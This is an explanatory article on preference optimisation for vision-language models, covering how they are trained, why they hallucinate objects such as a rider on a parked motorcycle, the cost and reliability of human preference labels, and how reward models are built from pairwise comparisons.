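# Preference optimisation for vision-language models, and the cost of human preference data and learned reward models

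## How a vision-language model is trained, from pretraining to preferences

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. Researchers also call these models large vision-language models (LVLMs), multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large multimodal models (LMMs). Developers usually train them in three stages. Pretraining gives the model general knowledge and teaches it to relate text to images. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it on judgements of which answers are better.

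The first two stages need only text for the model to imitate, but the third needs judgements of the model's own answers. Having people look at an image and compare two answers is a slow and expensive way to get them. Researchers have therefore tried using other models, automatically built pairs of answers and fixed rules instead. These substitutes differ in how much time and money they save and in how reliable their judgements are.

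Developers add a third stage because a fine-tuned model can still describe things that aren't in the image. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with the question "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" Nobody is riding it, but LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, answered that the person was a woman. A version with better fine-tuning data answered that the person was a man.

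### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all its computation on those vectors. To give the model an image, developers have to convert the image into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a token's vector.

Most vision-language models place two components, an image encoder and a projection layer, in front of the language model. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then mix information between patches, so that each vector reflects both local detail and the wider scene (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). Developers rarely train this encoder from scratch. LLaVA uses the one from CLIP, an earlier model trained on images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. The projection layer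 is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model takes as input.

In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projection layer converts each one into a vector of 5,120 numbers (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). Each vector corresponds to one patch in a 24 by 24 grid, with patches 14 pixels wide and an image 336 pixels wide. The motorcycle image would enter the language model as 576 "visual tokens" in the same sequence as the dozen or so tokens of the question. Newer models accept larger images and compress them. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a projection layer that merges each block of two by two patches into one token, so a photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels yields 4,800 patches and 1,200 tokens.

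Most of a vision-language model's parameters are in its language model. Qwen-VL, an early model from Alibaba, has 7.7 billion parameters in the language model, 1.9 billion in the vision encoder and 0.08 billion in the connector between them, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023).

Joining pretrained parts in this way is called late fusion, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still describes it as the method of most vision-language models. Visual information has to fit into an internal space that the language model formed before it was trained on any images, which *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) identifies as a bottleneck on what these models can do. Several developers have recently introduced images while the base model is still learning language. For example, Tencent's Youtu team mixes text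 and images throughout 15.2 trillion tokens of pretraining in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026). That model still uses a pretrained encoder to supply the visual features and a projection to place them in one sequence with the text, as in the design described above.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning optimise

Both stages use the same objective. Write $v$ for the visual tokens, $x$ for the text of the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the target text. The model assigns the target a probability one token at a time:

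$$p(y\mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid v,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the parameters to maximise this probability or, equivalently, to minimise the loss $-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid v,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$. The visual tokens appear only as conditions. Shapourian and colleagues note that developers don't include a loss for predicting them, because the model only has to produce text.

In pretraining, the target text comes mostly from captions, web pages and documents that contain pictures. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) froze an already trained language model and encoder and trained only the projection on 595,000 captioned images. Current models train on far more data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 67 billion tokens for a first phase that trains the projection alone, followed by about 2.1 trillion tokens with every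 component trainable. At this point, a model can write a likely caption for a picture of a motorcycle, but it has had little practice responding to what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions with example answers, and the loss counts only the answer's tokens. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that call for reasoning. People wrote almost none of this data. GPT-4 wrote the answers, using a version that accepted only text. Instead of the images, it received human-written captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes around objects, and it wrote as though it could see the scene. For the conversations, Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers. This filter is sensible, but it gives a model little practice at saying that a question does not fit the picture.

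### Why imitation leaves a rider on the motorcycle

A hallucination is a statement that the image does not support. The loss is partly responsible for LLaVA's invented rider, because it treats every token alike. Suppose an example answer reads "The motorcycle stands by the kerb and nobody is riding it." If the model divides its probability evenly between "kerb" and "roadside", that token adds log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. An even split between "nobody" and "someone" adds the same amount, so the loss penalises uncertainty about a synonym as much as uncertainty about whether there is a rider. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made the same criticism about models that summarise text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

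They also pointed to a gap between training and use. During training, the model predicts the tenth word of an answer from nine correct words supplied by the example, but in use it has generated those nine words itself. LLaVA's answer began by repeating the wording of the question, and after "The person riding the motorcycle in the image is", almost nothing but a gender can follow. Fine-tuning examples contain good answers, so the model gets no practice in recovering from a bad one.

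Removing bad examples from the training data does not obviously help. Sun and colleagues used an automatic scorer to filter out 30, 50 or 70 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning data, then retrained on the rest. The score on a general conversation test rose from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and results on three other benchmarks, two of them about hallucination, hardly changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback in imitation, where nothing marks an answer as wrong. They acknowledge that the scorer may instead have been too weak, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

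A language model can also answer questions about an image from habits learned in text. In ordinary text, a question about a rider's gender nearly always gets a gender in reply, so the model can produce that reply without using the image. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work showing related behaviour in text-only models, which judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining data. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points to two further tendencies, anchoring on whatever the prompt mentions and conforming to what the user assumes.

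For images, this effect can be measured with POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The right answer is no for half of the questions. Sun and colleagues report accuracies and yes-rates which imply that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA said yes to about 45 percent of questions about absent objects when the objects were chosen at random. The rate rose to about 71 percent when the absent object was one that often appears alongside things in the picture, such as a rider when the picture shows a motorcycle.

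Sun and colleagues describe two ways the example answers themselves also do damage. First, GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's data without access to the images, so some of its answers are false, and a model that imitates them learns false descriptions. Second, even when an answer is true, its writer does not know what the model's encoder can pick up. If an example names the brand on a distant sign that the encoder has blurred into a few pixels, the model can lower its loss only by guessing. Over many such examples, it learns to answer with confident guesses.

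Better data partly fixes this. Sun and colleagues added about 122,000 training examples built from existing human annotations. On POPE, the share of absent objects that the model confirmed fell to roughly 8 percent for random ones and 19 percent for the tempting ones. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because 83,000 of the new examples were yes/no questions like those in POPE. The same model described the woman on the motorcycle as a man, and on a set of 96 open-ended questions chosen to provoke hallucination, the share of its answers containing one fell only from 76 to 67 percent.

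### Training on judgements

The alternative is to sample answers from the model, judge them, and train on the judgements. In the motorcycle example, a developer samples several answers from the fine-tuned model. One says the rider is a woman, and another says the motorcycle is parked and has no rider. An annotator marks the second as better, and the two answers, with their image and question, become a preference pair with one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The rejected answer is a labelled example of the model's own mistakes, which imitation did not provide.

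A few terms recur in everything written about this stage. The policy, written $\pi$, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. A reward is a number that expresses how good an answer is. Often it comes from a learned reward model, a separate network trained on preference pairs to score answers as the annotators would. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage began. Stiennon and colleagues combined these into the quantity that their training maximised, here with $x$ standing for the whole prompt, which for a vision-language model includes the image:

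$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the policy's answers. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

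Researchers first used human comparisons as a training signal in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, and within two years others had applied the idea to language models. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had an early large success with summarisation. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and optimised a policy against it. Human judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone.

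Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the recipe from summaries to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, became the template for later assistants. One result is directly relevant to the motorcycle example. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. That comparison covers fine-tuning and preference training together, so it does not show the effect of preference training alone. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT, among other remaining faults, can fail to notice when an instruction rests on a false premise.

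In 2023, Sun and colleagues built what they describe as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its reply to the motorcycle question states that the motorcycle is parked and does not give a gender, but then discusses what "the rider" might be. On the 96 open-ended questions, the smaller version scored higher overall than its fine-tuned predecessor, but 68 percent of its answers still contained a hallucination.

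Three years on, models still accept false premises. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and Llama families on 258 photographs. On average, the models were right 97 percent of the time when asked whether an object plainly in the picture was there. When asked where an absent object was, they rejected the premise 73 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of the time when the absent object looked like something present, such as a magazine where the photograph has a newspaper. Scores on these lookalike objects ranged from 2 percent for the smallest Gemma to 75 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus, which had also helped to build the benchmark. When five of the models were run again with step-by-step reasoning, their average on lookalikes fell from 61 to 40 percent. The test did not include the strongest commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.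 A missing rider probably falls between the two kinds of absent object, because it resembles nothing in the picture but the picture suggests it.

The last stage can use very little data. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 0.006 billion for reinforcement learning, a ratio of about 2,800 to one. The expense comes from judging the answers, and *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) sorts these judgements by source. People can see that the motorcycle has no rider, and they can also weigh qualities that are hard to write down, such as helpfulness. Another model can compare answers at a fraction of the price, though it may be misled by the same question. A rule can check an answer against a stored correct one, which is cheap and transparent if the answer is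 a number or a multiple-choice letter. Rules are much less useful for free-form sentences, since there are dozens of ways to say that nobody is riding.

Collecting labels for this takes money and time. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each, while one project that Nguyen and colleagues describe took 58 annotators and experts two months. It is also difficult to build a reward model that stays reliable while a policy trains against it. Sun and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned model of the same family as the one that called the absent rider a man, and in their first experiments the reward model sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations it was meant to penalise.

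## Collecting human preferences about images, and what it costs

Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents for each comparison, but that covered only one step in a longer process. Someone also has to pick the images and questions, generate the answers, write the instructions, decide how to handle equally good answers, and check the results. Each step affects what a preference pair costs and what a model can learn from it.

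### Choosing images, questions and answers

Developers usually reuse existing questions. Sun and colleagues held back 10,000 conversations from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and replaced the last answer in each with new ones from their own fine-tuned model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, started from more than 10 million questions in public collections and kept about 30,000. In the original pool, 84 percent of the questions called for a short answer, 12 percent called for a long one, and 4 percent were multiple choice. A random sample would have contained few long-answer questions, so they changed the ratio to roughly five short-answer and four long-answer questions for every multiple-choice question. To vary the pictures, they sorted the images into 100 clusters by their CLIP vectors and drew questions from every cluster. They kept questions with near-identical wording, because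 "describe this image" is a different task for each image. The final set has 23,763 questions about images, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety.

The answers can come from the model in training or from other models. Sun and colleagues sampled from their own model at a temperature of 0.7, which is random enough for two answers to the same question to differ. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the image questions from four of the strongest models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B. This gives a smaller model better answers to learn from, but the errors annotators find are those of other models rather than its own.

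Two answers can also differ in ways unrelated to quality. For exam and maths questions, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test set for reward models, pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that a difference in style does not reveal which is right. Building these pairs meant sampling ten answers to each question and discarding the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, about a fifth of the total. Experts then read the answers that had reached the right result and rejected 40 percent of them because the reasoning was flawed.

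### Instructions and ties

People asked to pick "the better answer" have to weigh accuracy against usefulness, and they will do so differently. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their crowdworkers an order of priority. Workers first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If they judged that a tie, they then chose the answer that was more helpful or less incorrect. For a picture of a parked motorcycle, a curt answer that nobody is riding it should beat a detailed description of an imaginary rider. The resulting dataset records only which answer won, so a reward model trained on it gets no label showing whether that answer won on honesty or on helpfulness.

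*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media besides images, has annotators write their own criteria in full sentences and then mark, for each criterion, which of two outputs is better or whether they are equal. The annotators were the paper's own authors, so it is unclear how well this would work with crowdworkers.

Instructions also have to set a threshold for what counts as an error. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, some annotators marked answers down over details that the picture could not settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Looking only for errors was also too lenient on some answers, since "This is a photo of a person" contains no error but is a useless reply to a request for a detailed caption. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask only for major errors and major omissions.

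Ties remain even with good instructions, and a tie gives preference optimisation nothing to learn from. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded comparisons that most annotators called equal or on which all three annotators gave different verdicts. Zhang and colleagues kept tied questions by changing the answers. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen answer. If all were equally good, the annotator inserted a mistake into one and used it as the rejected answer. This keeps hard questions that would otherwise be dropped, but takes more work per question. The inserted mistakes may also not resemble the ones models make.

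### Correcting an answer instead of choosing one

Choosing between two answers works worst when they are long descriptions. Suppose one answer misreads the clock on a kitchen wall and another invents a bowl on the table. Annotators will disagree about which is worse, and whichever they choose, their choice doesn't give the model the correct time. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators rewrite only the segments of an answer that the image contradicts. The corrected text becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

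Yu and colleagues argue that any two answers differ in the quality people care about, in superficial habits that happen to go with it (such as favourite words), and in random wording. If the answers were written independently, a model has to learn from many examples which differences matter, and it may learn the superficial ones instead. An answer and its corrected version are nearly identical except for the mistake.

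Human annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41 percent of the corrections, positions for 20 percent, numbers for 17 percent, attributes such as colour for 10 percent, and actions for 5 percent.

They then trained Muffin on these pairs with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, so a corrected word counts no more than the words around it. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected tokens extra weight. With $y_u$ for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, they replaced the sum with

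$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$$

and set $\gamma$ to 5. In an answer of 60 tokens with 10 corrected, those 10 would normally make up a sixth of the score. With the extra weight they make up half. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer answers from getting a larger score merely because of their length.

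Training took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. When the model described pictures in detail, the share of its answers that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5 to 12.2 percent. On a broader set of 146 questions, where people checked for hallucinations of every kind, the share of answers containing one fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent. On the same questions, LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues had trained on 10,000 choices, scored 72.6 percent, and GPT-4V, then the strongest commercial model, scored 45.9 percent. The corrections also seem to have weakened the tendency to invent objects that usually appear in a scene, such as the rider on the motorcycle. Yu and colleagues checked how often models did this in four familiar settings, such as streets and kitchens. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 9.2 points higher in those settings than in general, GPT-4V's was 5.0 points higher, and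 the corrected model's was 1.7 points higher.

Some of this improvement came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of visual questions with human answers, which Yu and colleagues did before using the corrections. That step alone brought the overall rate down to 65.1 percent, half of the total fall. It didn't reduce the rate of invented objects, which the corrections then lowered from about 34 to 22 percent. The extra weight on corrected tokens made much less difference. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5 percent, two points worse, or about three answers out of 146. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the final model higher than Muffin for conversation but lower for detailed description and complex reasoning.

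Training on better example answers did not have the same effect. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers written by GPT-4V, the overall hallucination rate stayed at about 75 percent and the rate for objects rose from 34 to 45 percent. This fits the argument that training a model to imitate answers teaches it to guess at details its encoder cannot pick up.

To compare the label formats directly, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' choices. About 200 corrections were enough to match the resulting hallucination rate. That is far fewer labels, though each correction takes more effort than a click. The corrections also had the advantage of being made to Muffin's own answers, while the 2,200 choices were between answers from a different model. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of correcting answers from the benefit of judging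 the mistakes of the model being trained.

*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) also points out that hallucinated content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer, so a reward for the whole answer gives little information about which words to change.

### Scores, rankings and written reasons

Zhang and colleagues asked annotators for much more than a choice between answers. Annotators rated each answer on separate five-step scales for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics (safety, privacy and fairness). They gave a reason for each score, then ranked all the answers to the question and explained the ranking. The written reasons were later used to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score.

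Ranking four answers to a question can produce up to six preference pairs. The 30,000 questions yielded about 120,000 pairs, or about four per question. More than 50 annotators did the work over two months. Eight researchers in the field regularly checked the labels and sent poor ones back to be redone.

The 9,575 image questions with long answers took the longest. Zhang and colleagues put the average at more than 8 minutes each, which comes to at least 1,277 hours before any review. An appendix to the same paper gives 6 minutes, which would bring the total to about 960 hours. Both totals exclude the other 20,000 or so questions.

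The $3,000 for Sun and colleagues' choices is a price, while the 8 minutes is working time, so the two cannot be compared directly. The tasks also differed. Sun and colleagues paid a crowdworker 30 cents to answer one or two questions about two responses. In the 8 minutes, an annotator scored four responses in three respects, with reasons and a ranking that an expert might send back. The cost of that time depends almost entirely on the wage. At an assumed $15 an hour, a long question would cost $2, or 33 cents for each of its six possible pairs, which is close to what Sun and colleagues paid. However, these six pairs carry less information than six separate judgements, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

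Specialists cost far more. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour to recruit experts in mathematics and in 30 college subjects, from accounting to biology. At that rate, a question that takes 8 minutes would cost $33, and the 9,575 long questions would cost about $319,000. Few preference datasets need such expertise throughout, but a crowdworker cannot reliably judge an answer about a medical scan or a circuit diagram.

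### How often annotators agree

If annotators contradict one another, some of the labels must be wrong or arbitrary. Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts judge every item. Under the first version of the instructions, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct 61 percent of the time. After the instructions changed to focus on major errors and omissions, that figure rose to 75 percent. Since two experts still agree when the vote is two to one, a pair of experts then agreed about 83 percent of the time on average. When the experts judged which answer was better, the share of items on which they did not disagree rose from 63 to 75 percent. Clearer instructions therefore improved consistency about as much as one could hope for from a much larger budget, although the experts still disagreed on a quarter of the items.

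Preferences in ordinary use are less consistent. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had doctoral students label 100 comparisons from a public voting site. Leaving out ties, two students agreed 77 percent of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and the students made mistakes independently, 77 percent agreement would mean each student was right about 87 percent of the time, and 10,000 labels would include about 1,300 errors. With ties included, agreement fell to 59 percent. People often disagree about whether a difference is worth mentioning, even when they would agree on its direction.

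Inconsistency also appears when separate judgements are combined into a ranking. For *You Only Judge Once* (2026), 1,116 crowdworkers compared answers from 19 models to 497 questions about videos. They made about 94,000 comparisons, slightly more than one for each pair of answers. Some of the results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Removing enough comparisons to break every circle cut the number of links between answers by 22 percent, from 57,998 to 45,036. The procedure may have removed more than it needed to, but a developer who buys one judgement per pair can expect to lose a noticeable share of them.

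Related tasks suggest that annotators agree more when the question is more precise. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose which of two images matched a description. They were told to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and to ignore which image looked nicer. Agreement averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of annotators. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), annotators answered a vaguer question, which items were more similar in meaning. A majority agreed on 76 percent of the pairs, but the annotators were unanimous on only 29 percent. Neither study involved a model's written answers, so the figures don't carry over to them.

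Asking annotators to explain their judgements seems to improve agreement. In *InterMT* (2025), which collected judgements on long conversations that mix text and images, agreement was 5 to 10 percentage points higher when annotators also wrote reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements. This gives some support to the slower procedure in MM-RLHF, which required annotators to give reasons.

Several kinds of question cause most of the trouble:

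- **Long descriptions.** Zhang and colleagues found that even skilled annotators struggled to tell rich answers apart when the differences came down to a small error in one sentence. Yu and colleagues looked at existing rankings of such answers and judged their quality unsatisfactory.
- **Fine detail.** Some questions ask for information that is not in the picture at all, or that is too small to make out. Every model may then answer confidently, and the annotator has to notice that none of the answers can be right.
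- **Charts and mathematics.** An annotator has to work through the problem to judge the answer. The 40 percent of answers that Yasunaga and colleagues' experts rejected had all reached the right result, so a hurried annotator would probably have passed them.
- **Safety.** Two people can agree on what an image shows and still disagree on whether a model should comment on it. For one set of questions about bias, Yasunaga and colleagues relied on a fixed convention instead of a vote. Asked whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, the right answer is always "unclear".
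- **Taste.** For captions, jokes and stories, there may be no fact to settle the matter, and people fall back on style.

### Votes from public comparison sites

The last of these problems is easiest to see in the cheapest source of human preferences. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user uploads a picture and asks a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user votes for one. The voters are unpaid but get free use of the models. The site still has to pay for the answers or find sponsors for them, and screen uploads for illegal and private material.

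Arena collects far more votes than a research group could buy. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total. Images account for a small part of these votes, but the vision leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 20 February was based on 668,987 votes for 98 models. At 30 cents each, those votes would have cost about $200,000.

The votes are also fairly good. Chou and colleagues released 30,000 comparisons that 14,031 users had made in 2024. On the 100 comparisons that the doctoral students also labelled, users agreed with students 72 percent of the time, excluding ties, while students agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, the five-point gap could be chance. Model rankings based on 516 student labels correlated closely with rankings based on the users' votes (0.88). But averaging many votes into a ranking cancels out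 some errors that remain in the individual preference pairs.

Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and questions that most voters live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in technical fields, so the votes do not represent the general public. People more often ask for captions, jokes and creative writing, where taste matters most, when they compare two models, and more often bring homework and diagrams when they chat with a model of their choice. To protect privacy, Chou and colleagues removed content that showed human faces from the published data, so a model trained on these votes would learn little about describing people.

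Voters also have no instructions to put honesty first, and length sways them. To measure this, Chou and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into strengths. If models A and B have strengths $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability, $z$ is the difference in some feature of style, such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, $\gamma$ was 0.46 in captioning and 0.36 in creative writing, but only about 0.20 for coding and diagrams. A longer answer may really be better, so not all of this is bias. In captioning, however, a longer answer also has more room for hallucinations, and a user who glances at two long descriptions may not check either of them against the picture.

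Changes to the site can introduce new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its ordinary chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these contain longer and harder questions than the older votes, and that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from its scores, including those for vision. It does not correct the votes themselves, so anyone who used them as preference pairs would have to deal with the same biases in training.

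*You Only Judge Once* trained a reward model on 436,000 examples, including 7,198 votes from WildVision, a similar site for vision-language models. The votes made up less than 2 percent of the total, so we can learn little from the results about how a reward model trained only on votes would perform.

### Why labels go out of date

A preference label compares two particular answers. If later models no longer give answers like them, the label is still true but less useful for training. A thousand pairs from 2023 about riders who aren't in the image would probably do little to improve a 2026 model that mistakes a newspaper for a magazine.

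The same thing happens within a single training run. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike those the annotators saw. Developers of text-only models have dealt with this by collecting fresh labels in rounds. Sun and colleagues decided against doing so because of the cost, and because they saw no guarantee that more labels would make the reward model better at detecting hallucinations.

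Yu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much less preference labels help when they are collected on one model's outputs and used to train another. Training Muffin on corrections of its own outputs lowered its hallucination rate by about 15 percent in relative terms. Applying the same data and method to LLaVA lowered its rate by about 6 percent. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, but it is consistent with corrections working best on the model that made the mistakes.

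This affects slow, careful labelling most. MM-RLHF took two months to annotate, while Arena added eight models to its vision leaderboard between 2 and 19 October 2026 alone. Public votes stay more current because each new model starts collecting them as soon as it joins the site. The images and questions stay useful for longer than the labels. Zhang and colleagues took some of their questions from Sun and colleagues' 2023 dataset, but they generated new answers and paid people to judge them.

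## Building a reward model that imitates human judgement

A preference pair ranks only two answers. During training, a policy produces thousands of answers that nobody has judged, and each one needs a score. A learned reward model supplies those scores by generalising from the pairs. Its builders have to decide how to turn comparisons into a number and whether the model should write anything before giving it. They also have far fewer human comparisons to train on for images than for text.

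### From comparisons to scores

Annotators pick the better answer but don't assign it a number. To get from one to the other, builders use the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that turns public votes into rankings. It gives each answer a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths combined. An answer twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two times out of three. If we write the strengths as $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$, the chance depends only on the difference between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

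$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

In a ranking of models, each model has one fixed strength. A reward model instead computes a score $r(x,y)$ from the prompt $x$, including the image, and the answer $y$, so it can score answers that nobody has judged. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, that means minimising

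$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the answer that nobody is riding the motorcycle and 0.4 to the answer that the rider is a woman. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives a probability of 0.69 that an annotator prefers the first answer. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient on the scores would also be larger (0.69 against 0.31), so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, including some that the annotator mislabelled.

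The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Because adding a constant to every score for a question changes nothing, a score of 1.2 on a chart question and 0.4 on a caption don't show that the first answer is better. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* that their model's average score differed between kinds of task.

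The size of the gap is also easy to misread, because it reflects how predictable the annotators' choice is. If seven out of ten prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85, whether B's fault is a wrong colour or dangerous advice. A serious fault widens the gap only if it makes more people choose the other answer. Most pairs have a single label, and then the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if a second annotator would have disagreed. Near-ties are especially awkward for this loss, because it always favours a gap between the two scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) left such pairs out of the training data for *Skywork-VL Reward*.

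When annotators rank several answers, builders can split the ranking into pairs or use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $k$ answers in order from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two answers, this is the same as the pairwise loss.

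### A vision-language model that outputs one number

The simplest reward model is a vision-language model with a different last layer. The original layer converts the model's hidden state, the vector computed at the current position, into a probability for every possible next token. Builders replace it with a reward head, a small network that converts a hidden state into a single number. The reward model takes the image, the question and a complete answer, and outputs that number as the answer's score without generating text.

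Zang and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens and score the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues use only the state after the answer's last token, which can draw on everything before it. Both teams freeze the image encoder, which preserves what it learned in pretraining and saves computation, but also prevents it from learning from preference data to pick up details it misses.

The design of the head makes some difference. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several heads on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using the same 200,000 or so pairs. The test was VL-RewardBench, which has about 1,250 pairs and on which guessing would score 50 percent. Averaged over the benchmark's three categories, a single linear layer scored 70.3 percent, and two layers with a non-linear function called SiLU between them scored 75.6. Two layers with nothing between them scored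 only 71.0, which makes sense because two linear layers in a row can't compute anything that one can't. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 70.8, 68.6 and 72.7. Such uneven results suggest that some of the five-point gain is luck.

The training pairs probably matter more. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a single linear layer on the same base model as the final BaseReward, and trained on about a third as many pairs. It scored 77.7 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 72.8 percent for BaseReward.

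A reward model that outputs only a number doesn't show why one answer beat another, so it can learn any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, such as length. Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. When they trained without this filter, the policy that learned from the reward model scored higher on open-ended benchmarks, but they attributed this to the benchmarks' judges, which favour long answers.

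Writing style is harder to filter out. In the MM-RLHF dataset, the same few models answered every question, and the stronger models' answers were preferred more often. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a reward model could do well on this data by recognising which model wrote an answer, without checking the picture. Zang and colleagues' new data has a similar problem, because the chosen answers came from fine-tuning datasets and the rejected ones from their own model.

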